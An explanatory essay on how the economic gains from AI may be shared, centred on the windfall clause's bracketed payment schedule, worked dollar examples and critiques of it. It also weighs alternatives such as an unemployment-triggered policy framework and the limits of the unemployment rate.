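# Redistribution Pacts for AI Gains and the Conditions for Sharing Them Broadly

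## How AI gains are shared out, and what a redistribution pact is

Artificial intelligence adds to an economy's output when it lets people produce more in the same hours, or produce things that nobody could make before. Who gets the extra income depends on wages, prices, contracts, property law and taxes, and for the most part nobody has chosen the overall result. A redistribution pact is an agreement, made before the money arrives, that whoever ends up with very large gains from AI will pass some of them on. The best-known proposal is the windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to donate a rising share of its profits if they become enormous relative to world output (the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year).

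How much such a pact is needed depends on where the gains would go without one.

### Where a gain goes

Suppose an accounting firm charges $500 for a tax return that takes $400 of staff time, and an AI system cuts that cost to $150. If rival firms have the same system, competition pushes the price down and clients keep most of the $250 saving. If the firm has few rivals, it can keep charging $500, and its owners take the saving as profit. Accountants who know how to run the system and are in demand at other firms may bargain for some of the saving in higher pay. The AI company may set its fee high enough to collect much of the saving, then lose part of that to whoever sells it chips or land with a power supply. Economists call this last kind of income a rent, meaning payment for something scarce beyond what it would take to get the owner to supply it. Governments tax the wages, the profits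 and often the sale, at different rates and sometimes in different countries.

Lower prices probably spread a gain more widely than any other channel, though they are easy to overlook because nobody receives a cheque. People benefit in proportion to how much they spend on the things that get cheaper, so a household that spends most of its income on housing and food gains little from cheaper tax preparation.

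How much of the gain reaches customers depends a good deal on competition among AI suppliers. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech given as a US Federal Reserve governor, Barr (2026) described two extremes. AI could become a cheap commodity, so that start-ups use the same tools as the largest companies. Or a handful of firms could dominate, because more data and computing power yield better systems and because AI speeds up the development of further AI, which would let a leader extend its lead. In that second future, which Barr said he was not predicting, investment returns would go mainly to the owners of AI companies, and most other firms and their employees would fall steadily behind.

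### Pay, profit and whether machines replace people

Economists divide total income into the labour share, which goes to workers as pay, and the capital share, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent.

Suppose that output, measured in constant prices, doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 60% to 30%. Workers still receive 60, while owners' income rises from 40 to 140, so the whole gain of 100 goes to owners. Total pay is the labour share multiplied by output, so it grows whenever output expands by a larger factor than the share shrinks. If the share had fallen only to 45%, pay would have risen from 60 to 90. Pay can therefore rise while the labour share falls, and workers gain nothing only if the share falls steeply or output grows slowly.

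This matters mainly because ownership of capital is so unequal. In the United States, by Barr's figures, the bottom half of households hold less than 3% of wealth, the top tenth hold 59%, and the top thousandth hold 15%. If the owners' gain of 100 were divided in proportion to existing wealth, the top tenth would receive 59 and the bottom half less than 3. The real split would differ because wealth includes houses as well as shares, but probably not by enough to change who gets most of the gain. Owners who reinvest their returns would also own more capital when the next gains arrive.

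Whether the labour share rises or falls depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between machine work and human work, which measures how readily firms switch from one to the other when their relative price changes. Suppose machine work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use only about 5% more machine work for each hour of human work. The increase in use is too small to offset the lower price, so machines' share of total spending falls and workers' share rises. With an elasticity of 2, firms use about 20% more, and machines' share rises. With an elasticity of 1, the shares stay the same.

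The question is whether machines make human work more valuable or do away with the need for it. If software produces building plans for almost nothing, more people can afford to build, so bricklayers become the bottleneck and can charge more. But if customers find software translations good enough, translators lose work each time the price of those translations falls. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the report that worked out the proposal in detail, also puts the dividing line at an elasticity of substitution of 1. Below 1, wages rise even as automation spreads, and above 1 the wage share falls because the economy can keep shifting from people to machines.

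The elasticity differs between tasks, and it may rise as AI systems become able to do more of a job without help. O'Keefe and colleagues were most concerned about AI becoming able to do nearly everything a worker can. People would then be unemployable as well as unemployed, even if they had trained and looked for work. They based their case on a nontrivial probability of lasting harm to employment, not on an expectation that this would happen, and noted that experts disagreed about the rest.

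Barr cites an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first unaided and then with AI. The AI cut the average time by 40% and improved quality by 18%, and the people who had done worst on their own improved most. These results suggest that AI could make ordinary workers more valuable, but the experiment measured productivity, not pay or employment. An employer whose staff write reports faster can order more reports or hire fewer writers. This is the elasticity question again, and answering it requires data on pay and jobs.

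### What the US figures show in late 2026

American workers' share of income is at a record low on two measures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put the labour share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That figure covers businesses outside farming, which account for about three-quarters of GDP. Across the whole economy, employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929.

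The decline began long before the current AI systems. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, gives a labour share of 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000, about eleven points above the latest figure. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) covers a November speech in which Barr said that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. (Both articles also give 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, but that number predates a September revision of the national accounts, so the later 53.0% can still be the record low.) Generative AI did not start the fall, which began two decades before chatbots came into wide use. AI could be steepening it now, but the falling share alone cannot establish that.

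Pay can rise even when labour's share of income is at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose 2.1%. Much of the difference went to profits. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) records a rise in corporate profits of $206 billion in the third quarter, after a rise of $384 billion in the second. Some of that may well come from the rush to build data centres for AI, which raises the profits of chipmakers and construction firms even if no work has yet been automated. Nobody can separate the effect of this building from that of automation using the aggregate figures.

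If firms across the economy were replacing workers on a large scale, producing the same output with far fewer people, productivity (output per hour) would be growing unusually fast. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, though quarterly figures are volatile. That figure is preliminary, with a revision due on 8 December. It will probably go up, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis has since raised its estimate of growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, but one stronger quarter would not change the longer comparison much.

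The signs of AI are clearer in office jobs. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group that a former commerce secretary co-founded, compared white-collar employment with its 2005 to 2019 trend. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), they found about 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend would have given. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", rather than being laid off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy.

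A gap measured against a trend is only as reliable as the trend, and the researchers name two other possible causes: higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring spree. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) helps test these explanations, using monthly data on individual workers through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while that of experienced workers held steady. The estimate controls for shocks to each firm, so it should not reflect companies cutting back everywhere because borrowing had become expensive. It also holds when technology firms, where pandemic hiring had been heaviest, are left out. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than assists the person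 doing them, as one would expect if the elasticity is high for some kinds of work and low for others. The adjustment came through jobs and hardly at all through pay, so wage data alone would not have revealed it.

That is fairly good evidence that AI has made some office careers harder to enter, but not that it has caused a general loss of work. In July 2026 Barr still saw little sign of economy-wide displacement. However, the systems on sale at the end of 2026 are much more capable than those reflected in most of the data.

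### Redistribution, predistribution and the windfall clause

A society can change how the gains from AI are split in two broad ways. Redistribution moves income or wealth after markets have allocated it, through taxes, transfers or donations. Predistribution changes who owns assets, has skills and can use the technology, so that markets produce less inequality to begin with.

In the doubling example, a government would have to transfer 60 of the owners' 140 to workers, or about 43% of everything owners receive, to restore workers to 60% of an output of 200. Both groups would then have exactly twice what they started with. Predistribution could achieve a similar result without a transfer. If workers already owned half of the capital, they would collect 70 in profits on top of their 60 in pay. They would need to have acquired that half beforehand, either individually or through something like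 a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares for its citizens.

Some proposals mix the two. Irwin and Brown describe an essay in which Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, argues for putting full employment ahead of cash payments. He would spend revenue from AI-driven productivity on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This redistributes money, but its purpose is to keep labour markets tight, so that workers have other offers and can press for better wages themselves.

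The windfall clause is an unusual form of redistribution because a company takes on the obligation by contract, without a vote by any legislature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI developers could promise to give profits above some extremely high level to humanity as a whole. A group at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the suggestion into a policy proposal. In a short paper, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) stressed that companies should sign before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. They hoped the clause would provide a safety net for people who lose their jobs to automation, limit extreme inequality, reduce the danger of political upheaval, and strengthen the norm that AI should serve everyone. They acknowledged that taxation might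 be preferable overall, but a clause needs only willing firms and can send money across borders, which most taxes do not.

The longer 2020 report suggested treating annual profits of at least 1% of world output as a windfall, and set out a payment schedule under which the share owed rises with profits. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that the clause addresses "a narrow set of low-probability future scenarios" and is far from sufficient on its own.

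In the doubling example, the capital share could rise from 40% to 70% because thousands of companies each earned somewhat more, with none of them anywhere near 1% of world output. Workers would have gained nothing, and the clause would trigger almost no payments. It would trigger large payments only if one company, or a very few, had already captured a noticeable share of the world's income. Does such a promise help only in the worst case, when wealth is already extremely concentrated? And what else would make broad sharing likely, both in that case and in milder ones where no single company reaches the threshold?

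## How the windfall clause sets what a company owes

A windfall clause needs a rule for calculating how much a company owes based on its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues call this rule the windfall function, and they gave an illustrative version in their 2020 report. That version works like an income tax with four brackets, except that the brackets are percentages of world output instead of fixed sums of money.

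| Profits as a share of world output | In dollars, for 2026 | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

The dollar figures are based on the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s October forecast of just over $128 trillion in world output for 2026, as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

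Each marginal rate applies only to the profits inside its own bracket. If the profits of a signatory (a company that has agreed to the clause) rise from 0.9% to 1.1% of world output, it owes 20% only on the last 0.1%. Profit means a year's income before tax, added up across the company and its subsidiaries. A body such as the World Bank would supply the figure for world output.

### Two worked cases

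O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company with profits equal to 2% of world output. The company owes nothing on the first 0.1%. It owes 1% of the next 0.9%, or 0.009% of world output, and 20% of the remaining 1%, or 0.2% of world output. The total is 0.209% of world output, a little over 10% of the company's profits.

For a company with profits equal to 10% of world output, the early steps are the same, but profits equal to 9% of world output fall in the 20% bracket. That adds 1.8% of world output, for a total of 1.809%, or about 18% of the company's profits.

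Saffron Huang and Sam Manning's critique of the clause, in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, understates the payment in this second case by a factor of ten. They give it as "~1.81% of those profits" and picture a company's staff dividing less than 2% of its profits among billions of people. The 1.81% is a share of world output. Since the profits are a tenth of world output, the payment is 18.1% of profits. Their main complaint, that the clause acts too late, does not depend on this figure, but the impression that the company would hand over a token amount does.

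The next table shows the payment in dollars for both cases, plus a smaller and a larger one, and divides each payment equally among the world's roughly 8.3 billion people.

| Profits as a share of world output | Profits | Payment | Payment as a share of profits | Payment per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.28 trillion | $11.5 billion | 0.9% | $1.40 |
| 2% | $2.56 trillion | $268 billion | 10.5% | $32 |
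| 10% | $12.8 trillion | $2.3 trillion | 18.1% | $279 |
| 20% | $25.6 trillion | $8.7 trillion | 34.0% | $1,050 |

When profits double from 1% to 2% of world output, the payment grows about 23-fold, so nearly all the money depends on some company's profits rising well above 1%. Even at 10%, dividing the payment equally would give each person 76 cents a day, far too little to replace a wage in a rich country. The money would matter far more to the poorest people, and the schedule doesn't require equal shares.

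### What the schedule is meant to achieve

O'Keefe and colleagues listed six features that a good windfall function should have, then checked their illustration against them.

The windfall clause's payment formula is meant to be transparent, so that outsiders can easily tell whether a company has paid what it owes. This heads off disputes, makes the contract easier to enforce and earns the signatory more credit with the public. The formula uses brackets like those in income tax, which most people understand, and requires only the company's accounts and a figure for world output.

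The second figure, world output, depends on how it is measured. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126 trillion at market exchange rates and $223 trillion at purchasing power parities, which allow for lower prices in poorer countries. Using the larger value raises every threshold by about three-quarters. A company with profits of $2.56 trillion would owe $268 billion by the October market-rate forecast but only about $87 billion by the purchasing-power figure. O'Keefe and colleagues thought the ambiguities about world output could be reduced enough to make costly disputes unlikely. That seems right, since a contract can name one published series. But the parties would have to choose the series before signing, and their choice could change what a company owes by more than $100 billion a year.

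They also wanted what they call scale-sensitivity. If AI makes the world economy several times larger, a profit that would look like a windfall today might look modest, and brackets tied to world output adjust for this without renegotiation. So a company's profits can grow enormously without its owing a larger share of them, as long as the rest of the economy grows just as fast.

Adequacy means that the payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivated the clause. The report's example is set in 2060, using an OECD estimate that world output will then be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. A signatory earning $5 trillion that year, just under 2% of world output, would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion.

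That would fund a lot of good work, but it is small compared with a large fall in the labour share. In the earlier example, where output doubled and the labour share halved, restoring that share took a transfer of 30% of output. Under this schedule, a company earning 10% of world output would pay less than 2% of world output, so other measures would have to provide most of the transfer.

The 1% bracket has a different purpose, which is to make a signatory pay small amounts well before it earns a windfall. The report calls this pre-windfall commitment. A company that has paid for several years is used to paying and would find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. Early payments also give the organisations that will distribute the money a reason to set up their procedures while the sums are small, when people are more likely to argue about the merits than about their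 own interests. The rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, so the early payments should not be hard to afford.

Incentive alignment means a signatory should always be better off earning more. The schedule meets this condition because no marginal rate reaches 100% and the total owed never jumps. Suppose instead that a company passing 1% of world output had to pay 20% of all its profits. At the 2026 threshold of $1.28 trillion, its bill would rise from $11.5 billion to $256 billion, and it would need profits of almost $1.6 trillion to keep as much as it had just below the threshold. A company in that position might spend needlessly to hold its profits down.

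Even with smooth brackets, a company could owe less by spreading its profits across years, because the schedule applies to each year separately. A company that earns 2% of world output in one year and nothing in the next owes 0.209% of a year's output. If it could report the same profits as 1% in each year, it would owe 0.018% in total. Accounting rules limit this kind of shifting, but averaging profits over several years would be a simple fix.

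Finally, the schedule should keep signatories competitive with companies that have not signed, and leave them enough to invest. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the fact that only an extremely successful company would owe much. The 20% rate is slightly below the US corporate tax rate and the world average, so a signatory with windfall profits would gradually take on something like a second corporate tax. This aim conflicts with adequacy, since raising more money through higher rates leaves less for reinvestment.

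### What companies would owe now

In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues found that Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only existing firm with estimated profits above the first threshold, 0.1% of world output. Apple, the second most profitable firm in 2018, was at about 0.06%. A page later, they wrote that no firm yet earned enough to owe anything, which contradicts their estimate for Aramco. They found no company in history with profits above 1% of world output.

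Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run AI, has since crossed the first threshold. Its pre-tax profit for the year to 25 January 2026 was $141.5 billion, according to *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. Nearly all of that year fell in 2025, when world output was $118.2 trillion by the IMF's April figures. The threshold was therefore $118.2 billion, and Nvidia's profit was about 0.12% of world output. It would owe 1% of the $23.3 billion above the threshold, which is $233 million, or about three cents for each person in the world.

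Alphabet, Microsoft, Apple and Saudi Aramco also earn profits on roughly this scale, and each would likewise owe 1% of its annual pre-tax profit above the threshold. With the threshold at $118 billion, a company would need to earn $218 billion before tax to owe even $1 billion. The world's most profitable companies would therefore currently owe amounts comparable to ordinary corporate giving, as intended.

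Nvidia's profit is so close to the threshold that the amount it would owe depends heavily on what counts as profit. About $11 billion of its pre-tax profit came from interest, investments and other sources outside its main business. Fortune (2026) reported operating income of $130.4 billion and net income, after tax, of $120.1 billion. Nvidia would owe about $122 million based on operating income and about $19 million based on net income. If the contract measured world output at purchasing power parities, Nvidia would owe nothing. These sums are small for Nvidia, but lawyers could use them to see which definitions will be disputed when the sums are larger.

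Nvidia's growth also bears on the idea that the 1% bracket would serve as a rehearsal. O'Keefe and colleagues thought profits were unlikely to jump quickly from below 0.1% of world output to above 1%. Nvidia's pre-tax profit was $33.8 billion in the year to January 2024, and as a share of world output it nearly quadrupled over the next two years. A company that kept up that pace would pass through the 1% bracket in about three and a half years. Few companies sustain such growth for long, and Nvidia may not, but it was still growing in the spring, when it reported operating income of $53.8 billion for the first quarter of its next financial year. Four quarters at that level would total $215 billion, on which it would owe roughly $900 million under the clause.

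The 50% bracket, which applies to profits above 10% of world output, seems a little less far-fetched than it did in 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues found profits that large difficult to imagine because, even at a 20% profit margin, which they called unusually high, a company would need revenue equal to about half of world output. Nvidia's pre-tax margin in its last full year was about 65%, and at that margin a company would need revenue of about 15% of world output. The prospect is still remote, since a company would need about 90 times Nvidia's profit to reach the bracket.

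### Other ways to define the debt

O'Keefe and colleagues did not expect their illustration to be the best version, and they sketched several others. Some use different thresholds or a rate that rises smoothly instead of in steps. One would give easier terms to companies that are more likely to earn a windfall, because the same promise costs them more in expectation. That might persuade the leading companies to sign, but the companies most likely to pay would owe the lowest rates.

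A bigger change would be to base payments on market value, the total price of a company's shares. Managers can fairly easily depress reported profits by spending more or moving costs from one year to another, but depressing the share price would anger shareholders and often cost the managers money. Market value also reflects the profits investors expect, so payments could start before those profits arrive. One drawback, as the report notes, is that a company could owe money in a year when it makes no profit, and would have to borrow or sell shares to pay. Share prices also swing with investors' moods, so a company might pay a large sum based on profits that never arrive. And a charge on the same market value year after year would work like a wealth tax, so the rates in the table would need to change.

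The company could also pay what it owes in shares. It would issue new shares to a nonprofit when its profits or market value passed a set level. If a company with 1 billion shares issued another 250 million, the nonprofit would own 20% of the company, and the existing owners' claim on future profits would shrink to 80%. No cash would leave the company, so it could keep investing.

Unlike the cash schedule, a 20% stake gives the nonprofit 20% of every dividend, including dividends from profits below the old threshold, even if profits later fall. But the nonprofit gets no money until the company pays a dividend or the nonprofit sells shares, and a fast-growing company may pay no dividends for years. People who had lost their jobs would have to wait, or the nonprofit would have to sell early and give up later gains. Issuing all the shares at once would also bring back the sudden jump that the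 brackets avoid, because owners would lose a fifth of the company when it crossed the threshold. Issuing the shares in many small batches would soften this.

O'Keefe and colleagues saw shares as a possible answer to the worry that investors would avoid signatories. A company could raise money more easily by selling new investors preferred shares, which have a claim on profits ahead of the nonprofit's shares. But each sale would put more claims ahead of the nonprofit's, so a contract would need to limit how many preferred shares the company could sell. In the report's version, the nonprofit's shares would carry no votes, so they would spread the income from AI without spreading control over it.

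The nonprofit could instead hold contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares only if a stated event occurs. Banks issue bonds of this kind that convert when the bank is in trouble. The nonprofit's bonds would convert once the company earned windfall profits. The nonprofit would hold its claim from the day of signing, so the company would not have to decide again to hand over shares when they had become enormously valuable. However, the bond's terms fix in advance how many shares it converts into, so the nonprofit would receive the same stake whether profits barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it, unless the company issued several sets of bonds with different thresholds.

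A windfall clause can also cap investors' returns. Once a share has paid a set total in dividends, any further dividends on it are owed under the clause. The model was OpenAI's original cap, since abandoned, which limited its first investors to 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. A cap limits the fortunes of a few shareholders more directly than a charge on company profits, which may also fall on pension savers who own part of the company. But shareholders who have reached the cap may no longer care whether the company does well. A cap as high as 100 times might also produce no money to share for a long time, even if the company made very large profits.

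None of these versions specifies how the clause should fit with ordinary taxes, a question O'Keefe and colleagues left open because of its legal and economic complexity. US law lets a corporation deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income. In their example of profits equal to 2% of world output, the payment already slightly exceeds 10% of profits. Above roughly that level, a US signatory whose payments counted as gifts would owe tax on some of the money it gave away.

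## Whether the clause helps only in the most extreme case

Financially, the clause helps almost exclusively in the most extreme case, because a signatory owes large sums only once its own profits pass 1% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the clause could ease the disruption from advanced AI only if a company's profits triggered it, and that such cases might be a small part of the expected disruption. They also argued that the promise could do some good even if no company ever paid, by calming people's fears and strengthening a norm. Much of the case for the clause depends on this second claim, which is in tension with the footnote.

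### What signatories would owe in different futures

The table applies the illustrative schedule to five futures, again taking world output as $128 trillion.

| Future | Owed each year, as a share of world output | In dollars, for 2026 | Who gets most of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signatory earns 5% of world output | 0.809% | $1.04 trillion | The owners of one company |
| Ten signatories earn 0.5% each | 0.04% | $51 billion | The owners of ten companies |
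| Competition passes the gains on to users | Nothing | Nothing | Customers |
| Many people lose their jobs, but no company earns giant profits | Nothing | Nothing | Customers and the owners of many ordinary firms |
| A company that never signed, or a state, wins the race | Nothing | Nothing | That company's owners, or whoever controls the state |

In this comparison, one giant company earns $6.4 trillion in profit, and ten large companies earn the same total, $640 billion each. The ten together owe about a twentieth of what the giant owes. Each owes only $5 billion because none of its profit reaches the 20% bracket.

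The payment shrinks quickly as the number of companies grows. If two equal signatories shared the $6.4 trillion, they would owe 0.618% of world output between them. Three would owe 0.427%, and four 0.236%. Each extra company lowers the yearly total by about $245 billion, because it earns its own first 1% of world output at the low rates. Five companies earning exactly 1% each would owe 0.045% in total, and fifty earning 0.1% each would owe nothing.

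O'Keefe and colleagues had reasons to expect one or a very few winners. An AI system that applies what it learns in one field to another gives an advantage to a company with data from many fields, so the largest company may keep getting larger. But they noted that if such skills transfer poorly, AI might produce a separate monopoly in each industry, with one company dominating legal work and another medical diagnosis. Customers would still pay monopoly prices, and workers replaced by these companies would be no better off than under a single giant, but the clause would raise very little money.

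AI profits at the end of 2026 look more like the ten-company future than the one-company future. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter to 25 October, and its two earlier quarters added another $117 billion. If the last quarter only matches the third, the company will earn about $272 billion this financial year. That is 0.21% of world output, and a signatory with that income would owe about $1.4 billion. Nvidia's profits would have to grow almost fivefold relative to world output before the 20% rate applied to any of them. Several other technology companies earn nearly as much, so the industry's total profits could easily rise without taking any one company above 1% of world output.

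When competition passes the gains on to users through lower prices, the lack of payments isn't obviously a failure, but cheap AI can also put people out of work. Suppose every insurer buys the same inexpensive system and halves its claims staff. Premiums fall and no AI company grows rich, so the clause pays nothing to a claims handler who lost their job and now saves a few dollars a month on car insurance.

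The clause also does nothing if the winner never signed it. A government laboratory might have no profits to measure even if it signed, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that the schedule would need different units for anything but a for-profit company.

### Whether governments would act first

In their essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, Huang and Manning object mainly that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. They think governments would probably split up, regulate or nationalise an AI giant before it owed much. Their main example is the Bell System, the US telephone monopoly, whose revenue peaked in the 1970s at just under 2% of US output, or 0.4% of world output. Because the clause is based on profit, Bell would have needed a pre-tax profit margin above 25% to owe anything, and the US government broke it up anyway. The British East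 India Company had its own armies and ruled much of India, until the Crown nationalised it.

Governments acted slowly in both examples. The US Justice Department sued Bell's parent company in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. The East India Company had been ruling in Bengal for about a century when the Crown took over in 1858, after a major rebellion. An AI company growing as fast as Nvidia has lately could pass through the whole 1% bracket well before a case like Bell's was over.

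O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that US antitrust law does not forbid a company from being a monopoly or charging monopoly prices. A court can act only if the company gained or kept its position through anticompetitive conduct. If AI is a natural monopoly (one large supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several), a company could come to dominate it lawfully. Congress could still tax or regulate the company or change antitrust law, but it would have to pass a bill while the company lobbied against it.

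A break-up would also eliminate most of the clause's payments. If a court divided a signatory earning 5% of world output into ten independent companies with the same total profit, the total payment would fall from $1.04 trillion to $51 billion. Competition among the ten would probably lower prices, which is the purpose of a break-up, so customers would get some of the money back. But those customers might not be the people who had been relying on the clause's payments.

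Huang and Manning also argue that a company rich enough to trigger the clause could overturn it, get around it or ignore it. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, they extend this to taxes and basic income, saying that by the time people need such measures, the owners of AI may be too powerful to tax and citizens too weak to insist. That may be so, but it conflicts with the argument about Bell. A government that could dismantle the company could presumably also make it honour a contract, and a company strong enough to ignore its contracts could probably resist a break-up, so the two dangers are unlikely to arise together.

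The clause could still help between these cases, in a country where courts still enforce contracts but the legislature is too divided, or too heavily lobbied, to pass a new tax. A promise signed years earlier would be useful there because collecting on it would not require a new law. This situation seems realistic, though fairly narrow, and the clause would still need a signatory with profits well above 1% of world output.

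### What can be said for a promise that may never pay

O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to insurance against becoming unemployable. Fire insurance is worthwhile even though house fires are rare. If a single company earned 5% of world output, a binding claim to $1.04 trillion a year would be well worth having, even though it would come to only about $125 per person worldwide.

The comparison is weaker on another point, because fire insurance pays when the policyholder's own house burns down, whereas the clause pays when a company's profits are high. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. For example, a farmer whose policy pays out when a regional weather station records too little rain gets nothing if it rains at the station while the farmer's own fields dry up. Similarly, someone who loses a career to AI suffers the same loss whether one company or fifty earned the profits, but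 the clause pays only in the first case. So it is defensible for the clause to pay rarely, but its poor match with people's losses is a flaw.

The small payments in the 1% bracket are meant to get the distribution system working before large sums arrive. Nvidia's $1.4 billion would be enough to hire staff, build payment systems and run trials in several countries. But it comes to about 17 cents per person worldwide, too little to test payments to everyone, and the organisers would learn little about the political fights that would follow if the sum grew to a trillion dollars. Within those limits, this argument for the clause is sound as long as the companies that cross the first threshold have signed.

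O'Keefe and colleagues also hoped that the clause would give people something concrete to bargain over while circumstances are calm, before some of them are far richer and others resentful. Including actual percentages helps because people can calculate what the proposal would pay and object to it, as some have. One organisation working on the economics of AI is called the Windfall Trust, a name that O'Keefe and colleagues had used for one of their sketches of a body to distribute the money. None of this shows that the clause has changed what any company will eventually pay.

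The claim that a promise could calm people's fears is harder to accept. Workers might feel safer if AI companies pledged to share a windfall, but in most of the futures in the table they would be mistaken. A promise could also make companies feel entitled to behave worse elsewhere, or give them political cover. O'Keefe and colleagues considered this danger, which psychologists call moral licensing, and answered that the clause could be worth having despite it. That's true of almost any policy, and it leaves the size of the danger unknown.

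The best answer from the clause's proponents is that they offered it as a complement to other measures and said that futures without windfall profits would need different tools. This rebuts the charge that they meant the clause to solve the whole problem, but it also concedes most of Huang and Manning's point. If the clause covers only one of the possible futures, the others need something else, which might start with a different trigger.

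### A trigger based on unemployment

The most detailed recent alternative is the *Economic Policy Framework* from the AI company Anthropic (2026). It proposes that the US government prepare three sets of measures and choose among them mainly by the unemployment rate. Anthropic picked that rate because it is familiar, regularly measured and closely tied to the health of the job market.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
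|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with a lot of movement between jobs | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for employers that retrain staff instead of cutting them |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes, perhaps with a basic income, a public wealth fund or shares for workers |

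Some of these measures are meant to start before anything goes wrong. The investment accounts are in Tier 1 because money needs years to grow, so accounts opened after mass layoffs would come too late. Wage insurance, which tops up workers' pay when they move to a lower-paid job, could also start immediately. Anthropic reports encouraging results for it in the United States but weaker ones in Canada and Germany.

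At 10%, the priority becomes getting money to people quickly. A US programme from 1970 already extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but its triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Anthropic suggests an automatic trigger that works the same way in every state. At this level it would also support rules to slow how quickly firms replace workers, provided the rules applied to every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals.

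Tier 3 is much vaguer. As help stretches into years, benefits would move away from a person's old salary and towards the same basic amount for everyone. Anthropic lists possible sources of money, including higher capital gains tax, taxes on consumption and levies on AI use, but says it is not ready to recommend particular ones. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* also highlights that basic-income-style payments and new tax bases come only with unprecedented unemployment. A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in putting new taxes on AI last. However, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company is willing to help fund the measures it recommends, and it commits $350 million to research and an early-career fellowship programme.

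Anthropic also gives no figure for the start of Tier 3. US unemployment reached 10.8% in 1982, almost 15% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933, so "historical peaks" could refer to very different levels. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, though he has since moderated this view. If 1933 is the benchmark, even 20% unemployment would remain in Tier 2.

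These tiers are advice to lawmakers, so 10% unemployment would not oblige anyone to pay unless Congress had already passed the measures. The windfall clause is stronger in that respect. But a government can help people who lose their jobs even if no company earns giant profits, or if the company that does never signed the clause.

### What the unemployment rate misses

The official unemployment rate counts people who have no job and have recently looked for one. Suppose 1,000 people are working or looking for work, and 100 cannot find any, for a rate of 10%. If 40 of those 100 give up looking, the labour force shrinks to 960 and the rate drops to 6.25%, although nobody has found a job. Under Anthropic's scheme, that drop would move the economy most of the way back from Tier 2 to Tier 1.

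Young people who never get a first office job can disappear from the figures this way if they return to college or take a job in a café, for example. US data already suggest that much of AI's effect has come through employers hiring fewer people. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for people who have searched for a first job without success, but puts them in Tier 2, so a graduate would have to wait until the national unemployment rate approached 10%. That is less likely to happen when people stop looking for work, because they are no longer counted as unemployed.

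The unemployment rate also stays the same when someone leaves a $90,000 job for one that pays $45,000. Anthropic knows this and tells governments to watch pay, labour force participation, underemployment and the labour share as well, but it does not say what level of any of them should lead to action.

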